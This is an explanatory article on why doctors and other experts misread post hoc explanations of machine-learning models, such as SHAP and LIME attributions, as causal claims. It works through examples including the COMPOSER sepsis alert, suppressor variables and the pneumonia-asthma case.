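# Why domain experts read correlational explanations of AI models as causal, and how that leads them to trust unfit models

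## What is a post hoc explanation, and what do experts use it to decide?

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's predictions that a separate method produces after the model is trained. Developers use these explanations for machine-learning models that are too complicated for a person to follow. Doctors, lawyers, loan officers and other experts read them to decide how much to rely on a prediction. An explanation may be a bar chart, a short list of rules, a heatmap over an image, or a sentence about what would have changed the result. All of these describe the model, but experts often assume they also describe the patient or the defendant, or show that the model reasons soundly. Either assumption can be wrong even when the explanation is accurate.

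Emergency medicine is a typical setting for post hoc explanations. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar et al., 2024) describes COMPOSER, a model that two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began using in December 2022. Every hour, COMPOSER uses a patient's records to calculate a score for the risk that sepsis, a dysregulated response of the body to infection, will begin within the next four hours. If the score passes a threshold, the nurse sees an alert with the model's "top reasons" when opening the chart. The nurse then picks a reply: no infection suspected, treatment already in progress, or will notify the doctor immediately.

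A display of this kind might show a bar chart breaking down one patient's predicted risk of 45%, compared with a department average of 10% (the numbers are invented). Low blood pressure adds 20 points, high blood lactate adds 10, and an order for antibiotics adds 8, while the patient's age subtracts 3. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from the British research hub CHAI, discusses a very similar case and describes how the clinician will want to explain the top bar with a causal story, in which sepsis made the blood pressure drop. That may well be true, but the chart shows only that the model used blood pressure in its prediction.

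A prediction model is a formula, sometimes an enormous one, that a computer fits to past cases with known outcomes. Its inputs are called features. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features for each, including age, heart rate, a urea test and whether the chest X-ray showed a collapsed lung. Fitting adjusts the formula to bring its predictions closer to the recorded outcomes, so the model can use any feature that improves its predictions, whatever the reason. In the paper's model, a missing urea test lowers the predicted risk of death, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy.

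### Four kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction, as in the sepsis chart. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. Medical researchers now use SHAP routinely. For example, *Development and External Validation of an Explainable Machine-Learning Model* (2026) pairs SHAP charts for individual patients with a web calculator for the risk of lung complications after spine surgery.

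A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method that fits a surrogate around a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, collects the complex model's prediction for each, gives the most weight to the copies nearest the original, and fits a short weighted list of features to the results. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the list shows that sneezing and headache counted towards that prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. These weights are also attribution scores, so the categories overlap. A surrogate can also imitate a whole model. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses nested if-then rules about defendants, one of which labels a person risky if they have a prior arrest and have failed to appear in court before.

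A saliency map is a heatmap marking the image regions that an attribution method scores highly. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes a neural network that learned to identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. Heatmaps showed that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Such a token can become a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but fails elsewhere. Pneumonia rates also vary by location, and in this study 41.1% of patients with portable X-rays on inpatient wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. A network that can tell where an X-ray was taken can therefore use the location to help predict pneumonia, without any evidence from the lungs.

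A counterfactual explanation states which input change would have changed the model's prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have been offered one on £45,000. For the sepsis patient, the explanation might be that the score would have stayed below the threshold if systolic pressure had been 115 instead of 85. Wachter and colleagues state that such an explanation covers only the beliefs of whoever or whatever made the decision, which "need not reflect reality", and that one can give it without knowing any causes in the world.

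### Watching a thing and changing it

The easiest way to see the difference between correlation and causation is to compare observing something with changing it. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a work on learning causal structure from data, uses the example of a barometer. Someone who records the weather and the barometer reading every day will find that high readings go with good weather, so the reading is a good guide to the weather. But pushing the needle to "high" by hand does not change the weather. In the notation of causal inference, P(good weather | reading = high) is the probability of good weather on days when the barometer is observed to read high. P(good weather | do(reading = high)) is the probability when someone forces the reading to high, and it equals P(good weather), the rate over all days.

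Blood pressure in the sepsis case is much like the barometer. Sepsis lowers blood pressure, so a low reading is a warning sign. A drug that raises the pressure may protect the patient's organs, but it does not clear the infection.

Prediction models learn from observational data, which is enough when the task is prediction. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-creator Lundberg, warns that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal". Its example uses simulated customers of a software firm. Customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew their subscriptions, because people who need the product use it heavily, encounter its bugs and bother to report them. The finance department can forecast revenue from that pattern, but adding bugs would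 not help the firm keep customers. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal less likely.

### Three inferences from one chart

A clinician looking at the top bar of the sepsis chart may draw any of three inferences. The first is that low blood pressure drives the prediction, so changing the recorded value to normal would lower the model's score, though it wouldn't help the patient. The second is that low blood pressure causes the sepsis, so preventing the drop would prevent the illness. The third is that the model is fit to deploy because it bases its predictions on sensible factors. Each inference needs a different test. Rerunning the model with a normal value settles the first in seconds. The second needs an experiment on patients or a causal argument from other knowledge. The third needs a record of how the model performs on new patients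 and what the staff do with its alerts.

Even the claim about the prediction doesn't automatically follow from the bar. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference group. These associations can be read as causal, even about the model, only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. CHAI also advises against reading SHAP and LIME as causal.

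Small changes to the sepsis case can make any one of the three inferences true while the other two are false. One example is the bar for the antibiotic order. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so in past records the order predicts sepsis very well. Deleting the order lowers the score, so it is a cause of the prediction. But it is not a cause of sepsis, and a model that relies on it is unfit for early warning because the alert arrives after the doctor already suspects an infection. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* relays a comment from the senior author of one evaluation that a sepsis algorithm had used antibiotic orders as a key input, with strong results on past data and weaker ones in use. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* classifies such cases as information leaks, where the training data contain something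 that would not exist when the model is used.

Or suppose the chart ranks chemotherapy first. Chemotherapy does raise the risk of sepsis, because it weakens the immune system. But suppose the model doesn't use it and relies instead on a code for the cancer ward, where most chemotherapy patients stay, and the explanation method has wrongly credited chemotherapy for the ward code's effect. The chart then shows a real cause of sepsis that does not drive the prediction. This model is also a poor candidate for deployment, since it will make errors once the hospital moves the ward.

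A model can also be fit to deploy even if the chart explaining its predictions is wrong. If a sepsis model has done well on new patients for a year, and its alerts get antibiotics to septic patients sooner, the hospital would be right to keep it. That holds even if the chart attributes a prediction to low blood pressure when the model relied on breathing rate and temperature, and low blood pressure didn't cause the sepsis either.

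In the best-known real case, recounted by Caruana and colleagues, a rule-learning system in the 1990s found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Asthma therefore lowered the predicted risk of death without protecting anyone, and a model meant to decide who could safely stay at home would have kept some of the most endangered patients out of hospital. But whether a model is fit depends on what it is used for. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls a later pneumonia model with the same asthma pattern a good one for health insurers, who only need to forecast, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

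The same mistake can happen outside medicine. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a tool that scores job-seekers for their risk of long-term unemployment, with an explanation that lists the age group "56+" as a contributor. Being over 55 causes the algorithm to give a high score, but the explanation provides no evidence about whether being over 55 causes long-term unemployment in the labour market.

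### One patient, or every patient

What an expert needs from an explanation depends on the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. The nurse with the COMPOSER alert has to decide about a single case, whether to call the doctor about this patient now, and can also go and look at the patient. Boussina and colleagues report that in earlier work, only about one alert in five was correct at the threshold UC San Diego chose. A model with that many false alarms can still be worth having if checking a patient takes little effort and missing a case does serious harm.

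Approving a model for use is a deployment decision, usually made by other people, such as a hospital committee or a court administration. They are deciding for thousands of future cases at once, most of which they will never see, and the evidence in the following examples does not come from a bar chart. At UC San Diego, physicians first reviewed the output of COMPOSER, a sepsis model, in a silent trial. After the launch, the team checked every two weeks what share of sepsis cases the model caught and what share of its alerts were right, and planned to retrain it if performance fell too far. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a silent run of a model from Epic, the hospital-software company. That model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each health system sets its own alert threshold after local tests.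 Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, a letter to an emergency-medicine journal, argues that evaluation should not end with accuracy but should test whether the alert changes care safely, with faster antibiotics, a bearable number of alerts and no rise in overtreatment.

People still use explanations when deciding whether to deploy a model. *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Predictive Model For Heart Failure* (2026) includes SHAP charts because clinicians may be reluctant to adopt a model that lacks transparency. Lakkaraju and Bastani say that local explanations, which cover one prediction, suit an expert who will review every output, while global explanations, which cover the whole model, suit validation before deployment. Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing the evaluator a small, representative set of explained predictions. Their strongest argument is a data set in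 which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis. The accuracy figures look excellent, but an explanation that lists "patient ID" reveals the fault. The explanation helps here because anyone can see that an ID number has no place in a diagnosis. It would help less if the faulty feature looked medically relevant, as an antibiotic order does.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and alignment with prior knowledge

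Fidelity is one of at least three standards researchers use to judge explanations. It measures how often a surrogate gives the same prediction as the model it imitates. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) lists it alongside accuracy, which compares predictions with true outcomes. A rule list that agrees with a sepsis model on 95 out of 100 patients has a fidelity of 95%, even if both make wrong predictions for half of the patients.

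An explanation is faithful if it names the features the model really uses. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) write in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* that the features at the top of the list must be important to the prediction and those at the bottom less so. An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. In the cancer-ward example, a rule list built on chemotherapy would agree with the model nearly every time but always name the wrong feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani exploit this difference in an experiment on bail decisions. Researchers use the two terms loosely, and Ribeiro and colleagues treat "local fidelity" and being "locally faithful" as the same property.

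An explanation aligns with prior knowledge if it names the features an expert expects. Han and colleagues give the example of a dog detector, where a heatmap over the dog aligns with prior knowledge and a heatmap over the background does not. If the detector has actually learned to spot lawns, a faithful heatmap highlights the grass, which looks wrong but gives an evaluator a reason to question the model. A heatmap over the dog would look right but misrepresent what the model uses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) similarly distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario".

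## What does an attribution score measure, and when may it be read as a cause?

An attribution score measures how much a model's output changes when one feature goes from unknown to the value recorded for a patient. A prediction model cannot run with a missing value, so the attribution method has to substitute something for it. The substitute can affect whether a feature's score is high, zero or opposite in sign, yet readers of a chart of these scores rarely learn what it was.

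### Sharing out a prediction

In SHAP's version of the game-theory problem, the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Let v(S) stand for the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

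where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features already known. The first bracket is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The result is the same as revealing the patient's features one at a time, noting how far the output moves at each step, and averaging over every possible order. Two features have only two orders, so the formula shrinks to

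φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

where ∅ means that no feature is known. For φ₂, swap the 1s and 2s.

The scores always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. In the invented sepsis chart, the bars of +20, +10, +8 and −3 add up to 35 points, the difference between the department's 10% and the patient's 45%. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because each added feature doubles the number of sets, and the 46 features in the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion. General-purpose versions of the software therefore use a sample of the sets.

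LIME does without the sets. It looks for the weights w that make a linear formula imitate the model f on altered copies x′ of the case, by making this total as small as possible:

Σ nearness(x′) × [ f(x′) − (w₀ + w₁x′₁ + … + wₙx′ₙ) ]² + a penalty on large weights

The term in square brackets is the formula's error on one copy. The weights w are slopes that describe how steeply the output changes around this patient. A SHAP score instead measures how far a feature moves the output from its average. If the model is a weighted sum, LIME returns roughly the weight wⱼ for feature j, while the usual SHAP score is wⱼ times the gap between the patient's value and the average value. A patient with exactly average blood pressure therefore gets a SHAP score of zero for blood pressure, even if the model depends heavily on it.

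### Two ways to leave a feature out

The filler for the unknown features can come from two places. The marginal version keeps the patient's values for the features in S and draws the rest from the whole population:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional version draws the rest only from people who share the patient's known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose the only known feature is a systolic pressure of 85. The marginal version fills in a lactate level from any patient in the department. The conditional version fills in a lactate level from patients whose pressure was also 85, many of whom are very ill. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two versions give the same result only when the features are independent of each other, and clinical measurements rarely are.

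The first worked example separates the two versions. A model has two inputs, x1 and x2, but its formula is f = x2, so it ignores x1. In the data, x1 is an exact copy of x2, and both average 0. (A hospital might store each temperature on two forms, with the model using only the second.) For a patient with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
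|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the second row. Under the marginal version, knowing x1 leaves x2 to come from the whole population, where it averages 0. Under the conditional version, x1 = 1 means that x2 must also be 1. The scores follow from the two-feature formula:

- Marginal: φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, and φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1.
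- Conditional: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5, and φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5.

The conditional version gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of this example to argue that the marginal scores are the right ones. Their argument begins by separating a real property of the patient, such as body temperature, from the number that someone enters into the program. Nobody needs a theory of disease to know how the numbers relate to the output, because the program computes the output from them. The inputs cause the output. If someone sets the inputs in S by hand and leaves the others alone, the others keep their usual distribution, so

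E[ output | do(x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal version of v(S). Marginal scores therefore do give causal information, but about the program. Janzing and colleagues explicitly leave aside causal relations outside the computer.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores with the conditional version but computed the marginal one as a convenient approximation, assuming that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by approximating the conditional version better. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version was the right one to use all along. In their simulations with linear models, the marginal scores were much closer to each feature's known contribution. The simulations are weaker evidence than the argument, though, because the "known contribution" Janzing and colleagues chose for a linear model is the marginal score by definition.

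Computing marginal scores involves running the model on patients who could not exist, such as one with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 in the example, and its output for them may be meaningless. Conditional scores avoid this problem. They measure how much we learn about the prediction from a feature's value, which can be worth knowing but is a poor guide to whether the model uses the feature.

### A feature with no link to the outcome

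Marginal scores can be completely accurate about the model and still mislead a reader about the outcome. In the second example, the outcome is a quantity z. The first feature is z plus interference, x1 = z + h, and the second is the interference alone, x2 = h. The interference is independent of z, and both average 0. The model subtracts the second feature from the first, f = x1 − x2 = z, so its predictions are always correct.

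Take a patient with z = 1 and h = 2, which makes x1 = 3 and x2 = 2. With nothing known, the expected output is 0. With only x1 known it is 3 − 0 = 3, with only x2 known it is 0 − 2 = −2, and with both known it is 1. So

φ₁ = ½(3 − 0) + ½(1 − (−2)) = 3

φ₂ = ½(−2 − 0) + ½(1 − 3) = −2

The second feature, x2, scores −2 even though it has no association with the outcome z, so knowing x2 alone does not help predict z. Using conditional scores does not solve the problem. If z and h follow bell curves of the same width, the best guess of z from x1 = 3 is 1.5, and the conditional scores are 1.25 and −0.25. LIME's slopes would be about 1 and −1.

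Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) works through the same example with one sign reversed, and also gives a clinical one. A disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age to tell whether a reading is abnormal. The attribution chart could then show age as lowering the risk, and a doctor might conclude that being older protects against the disease.

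Haufe and colleagues list the methods that give suppressors a non-zero score, including both versions of SHAP, LIME, counterfactual explanations and several methods for making saliency maps. Reading a simple model's weights directly leads to the same problem, since the formula in this example gives x1 a weight of 1 and the suppressor, x2, a weight of −1. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that looking only at the highest-ranked features doesn't help either. For a patient with z = 1 and h = −2, the marginal scores are −1 for x1 and +2 for x2, so the suppressor ranks first.

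The score for x2 is still faithful. Removing x2 makes the model's predictions worse, so a feature-deletion test would confirm the chart. The confusion arises because changing the recorded x2 is different from changing the interference itself. Editing the record from 2 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3. If the interference drops from 2 to 0, x1 falls along with x2, and both the output and the outcome stay at 1.

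Auditors can misread attribution scores as easily as doctors can. A high score for sex or race may reflect discrimination, but Haufe and colleagues note that the model may instead be using the attribute to remove its influence from another feature, and an auditor cannot tell which from the score alone.

### A helpful drug that scores as a danger

In the third example the feature does affect the outcome, and the score has the wrong sign. Half of the patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The drug helps everyone:

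| | Death risk untreated | Death risk treated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 40% |
| Mild | 10% | 8% |

Now someone trains a model whose only input is whether the patient got the drug. Because doctors favour the severe patients, 80% of the treated group is severe, and so is 20% of the untreated group. A model that fits the data perfectly will predict

- with the drug: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 8% = 33.6%
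- without the drug: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

Half of all patients get the drug, so the average prediction is 25.8%. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the average, and the marginal and conditional versions are the same because there are no other features to fill in. For a treated patient, the drug's score is 33.6 − 25.8 = +7.8 points.

If doctors treated everyone, the average death risk would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 8% = 24%. If they treated no one, it would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. The drug therefore lowers the average risk by 6 points, although the chart shows it adding 7.8. The model correctly predicts more deaths among treated patients in these records, and the score is faithful to the model, but doctors who withheld the drug because of the chart would cause avoidable deaths.

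### The asthma patients

The pneumonia patients with asthma are the real counterpart to this example, with the signs reversed. Their asthma was dangerous but looked protective because it brought them better treatment. The case comes from a mid-1990s project in which a group of institutions compared several kinds of model.

Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate candidates, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team rejected the networks anyway, reasoning that if the less accurate rule-learning system had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks must have learned it from the same records.

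They knew they could fix the asthma problem in a network by dropping the feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. They were more worried about patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually aggressive care, for example, and a network would then treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk and recommend sending these women home. So the team chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could find the weight for asthma in the formula and change it from negative to zero or positive.

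Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the data. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but left the question for further investigation. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effects in pneumonia records from 1989. After adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, the odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

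Such patterns persist despite better medicine. Lengerich and colleagues also studied three decades of intensive-care records from a single hospital. Very high blood sodium is dangerous, yet patients above 155 units had a lower risk of death than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. In the newest records, risk peaks at moderately raised creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, and then drops sharply for the worst readings. The drop coincides with heavier use of a form of dialysis. This fits the treatment explanation well, but matching timing and thresholds don't prove it. Any accurate model trained on these records will predict a fairly low risk of death for some of the sickest patients.

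The asthma case needs a different remedy from the drug example. In the drug example, severity comes before the drug and influences both who receives it and who dies. Intensive care comes after asthma and is how asthmatic patients survived. To know what would happen without intensive care, the team needed P(death | asthma, do(sent home)), but the records held few asthmatic patients who had been sent home.

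### What a causal reading of the outcome requires

A score can sometimes support a conclusion about the world. The marginal formula closely resembles a standard formula in causal inference, which Janzing and colleagues use to introduce their argument. Suppose researchers have measured a set of variables W that accounts for every common cause of a feature X and the outcome Y, and that contains nothing X affects. Then the expected outcome after forcing X to the value x is

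E[ Y | do(X = x) ] = the average of E[ Y | X = x, W ], with W drawn from the whole population

If the model f replaces the true conditional expectation E[ Y | X, W ], the right-hand side becomes the marginal v for the feature X. In the drug example, the model then needs severity as a second input. With the first input set to "drug" and severity drawn from all patients, the expected output is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 8% = 24%. With the first input set to "no drug", it is 30%. These values equal the death rates from treating everyone and treating no one, and they replace the misleading 33.6% and 18%.

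The substitution requires three things. The first is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, which is needed to decide which variables belong in W. W should include severity but not the patient's blood pressure an hour after the dose, since the drug may work by changing it, and holding it fixed would hide part of the benefit. Records alone usually cannot show which way the arrows run, although some newer attribution methods accept a graph as an input.

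There must also be no unmeasured confounding, meaning no common cause of the feature and the outcome that W fails to account for. In the drug example, omitting one such cause reversed the sign. Finally, the model has to be close to the true conditional expectation for every combination of values that the calculation uses. High overall accuracy does not guarantee this. If doctors gave the drug to nearly every severe patient, the data would contain hardly any untreated severe patients. The model's estimate for them would be close to a guess, but this would barely lower its overall accuracy.

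Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove a related result for a simpler measure than the Shapley value. They switch a yes/no feature on and off in the model, hold the other features fixed, and average the change in the prediction over all patients. This average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that there are no unobserved variables, no feature is an effect of the outcome, the model reproduces the true probabilities, and the data reflect every dependence in the causal graph and no others. When some causes are unobserved, the average can also differ from zero for features that are not causes. If an unobserved cause has no stand-in among the features, Cheng and colleagues rule out a causal reading.

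They argue that experts can usually tell which features come before the outcome, and that is probably true. But many diagnostic models fail this condition because they use effects of the disease as features, such as low blood pressure and high lactate in sepsis. Causes can also be indirect. A feature that affects the outcome only through another feature in the model can be worth treating and still score close to zero, as *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates in a small simulation.

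Even when every condition holds, the Shapley value is not the size of the effect. Take a severe patient who got the drug, and give the model both features and perfect accuracy:

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| drug | 24% | 33.6% |
| severe | 45% | 42% |
| both | 40% | 40% |

The marginal score for the drug is ½(24 − 25.8) + ½(40 − 45) = −3.4 points. The conditional score is ½(33.6 − 25.8) + ½(40 − 42) = +2.9 points. For the same patient and the same flawless model, the drug therefore appears to help in one chart and harm in the other. It actually lowered this patient's risk by 10 points, from 50% to 40%. The marginal score gets the direction right but understates the benefit, because it compares the patient with an average that already includes many treated people. Subtracting the model's output without the drug from its output with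 the drug would have given the correct figure.

### When methods disagree

Practitioners often run into such contradictions. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists said that methods disagreed when their top features differed, were ranked in a different order or had opposite signs. Nearly all said the raw numbers were not comparable, because LIME reports slopes and SHAP reports shares. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

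That interviewee was using prior knowledge to choose between explanations, which favours whichever one looks sensible. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between explanations to choices that method developers leave unstated, such as what stands in for an absent feature. On that view, two conflicting explanations may both be correct answers to different questions, and a reader needs to know those questions to use either explanation.

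### What the scores cannot reveal about the model

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attribution scores can lead to wrong conclusions even when they are read only as facts about the model, not about the outcome it predicts. Their theorem covers any method that, like SHAP, is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

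An attribution score can mislead even when a model has only one input. Suppose the input is blood pressure, the average prediction is 10%, and the model predicts 45% for every pressure between 75 and 95. A patient at 85 gets a score of +35 points, yet moving the pressure to 80 or 90 would not change the prediction. Another model with the same average might predict exactly 10% at 85 but have a steep slope there. The patient's score would then be 0, although a small change in pressure would change the prediction. The score depends on the model's output for patients with very different pressures, but the reader wants to know what would happen if this patient's pressure changed slightly.

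The theorem generalises this to any two ways a model might behave near a patient, such as its prediction rising or falling with blood pressure. If the class of possible models is flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined together, as neural networks are, it contains a model of each kind with identical scores. No rule for reading the scores can tell the two models apart, so any test based on the scores has a sensitivity and specificity that sum to at most 1, no better than a coin toss.

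This is a worst-case guarantee, and the scores might be more reliable for models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the scores could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but were no better than chance on images. Every method in the study gives the right answer for a model that is just a weighted sum.

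Janzing and colleagues' argument still holds despite this result. Marginal scores do measure the effect of an intervention on the model's inputs, but the intervention replaces the patient's value with a random one from the population. A doctor who wonders how a slightly higher blood pressure would change the prediction is asking about a different intervention. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating that question exactly and then running the model on many altered inputs to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's reaction to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, as long as the output cannot change faster than a known rate. A computer can easily do that many runs, but the method requires access to the model.

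*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) adds a different kind of limit, which arises when developers retrain the same model with a different random seed. If two features are strongly correlated, the model from one run may rely mainly on the first and the model from the next run on the second, with equally good predictions. No ranking of the features can then be faithful to every model, stay the same across runs and avoid ties. The proof is short and has been checked by computer. In a survey of 77 public data sets, the rankings were unstable in 68%. In lending data, where income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated, the main reason given in a customer's refusal letter could depend on the seed. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties. This makes the ranking stable, but it then describes a group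 of models, while a bank or hospital normally runs only one.

Correlation is not the only source of trouble. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two independent yes/no features, where all four combinations are equally likely. If x1 = 1, the model's output is 1 whatever x2 is. If x1 = 0, the output is −½ when x2 = 0 and 1½ when x2 = 1. For the case x1 = 1, x2 = 1, only a change in x1 can alter the output. The expected output is ¾ with nothing known, 1 with x1 known, 1¼ with x2 known and 1 with both known, so

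φ₁ = ½(1 − ¾) + ½(1 − 1¼) = 0

φ₂ = ½(1¼ − ¾) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

The feature that matters, x1, scores zero because its two contributions cancel, while x2 receives the entire attribution even though it makes no difference to this prediction. The marginal and conditional versions of the score agree here, so choosing between them doesn't fix the error. Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores that depend on whether fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction, which fixing x1 at 1 does and fixing x2 at 1 does not.

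## Why do people hear causes in an explanation, and has this been measured?

People who read an attribution chart rarely see the formulas behind it. A nurse or a judge sees a short list of factors with bars of different lengths and has to decide what kind of reasons they are. Research on how people explain things gives good reason to expect that readers will assume the factors are causes. In two studies, lay people drew unwarranted causal conclusions from explanations of AI predictions. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly on doctors, lawyers or other experts.

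### What people want from a why-question

When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know what caused it. Someone who asks why a kitchen flooded wants to hear that a pipe burst, not that the hall carpet is wet, even though a wet carpet may be an excellent predictor of a flooded kitchen. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which proposes a version of SHAP that uses causal knowledge, starts from this link between explanations and causes. It notes that people explain events by citing causes, and that they often state causes to answer a "why" or "how" question.

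A clinician who asks why a patient's risk is 45% could be asking why the model produced that number or why the patient is in danger. The bar chart addresses the first question, but it looks like an answer to the second because it shows the patient's own blood pressure and lactate.

People also express causes by describing what would have happened otherwise. "If I'd set the alarm, I would have caught the train" implies that not setting the alarm made the speaker miss the train. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) describes earlier research by McCloy and Byrne about a runner who takes a painkiller for a sprained ankle, becomes tired as a side effect and loses the race. When people know of another painkiller without side effects, they judge that the first one caused the defeat. When the alternative would also have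 tired the runner, they blame the first painkiller less, although it had the same effect in both versions. Counterfactual explanations of predictions have the same form. A nurse who reads that the sepsis score would have stayed below the threshold at a pressure of 115 learns something true about the model, but in wording that people normally use to say what caused an event.

That wording can be persuasive by itself. *Imaginative Thought* describes experiments in which people chose between two programmes and then learned that an AI system recommended the other one. When the system added that past outcomes would have been worse under their own choice, about a third to nearly half of them switched. A matching causal explanation, that past outcomes were good because of the recommended programme, did not seem to have this effect. The experiments measured only changes in decisions, so they can't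 show whether participants also formed new beliefs about causes.

People tend to think they understand mechanisms better than they do, which may make them slow to notice a mistake. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip and a can opener. Participants then explained four of them in writing, as a chain in which each step causes the next. Next they answered a question that requires knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have found the illusion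 in experts as well as novices.

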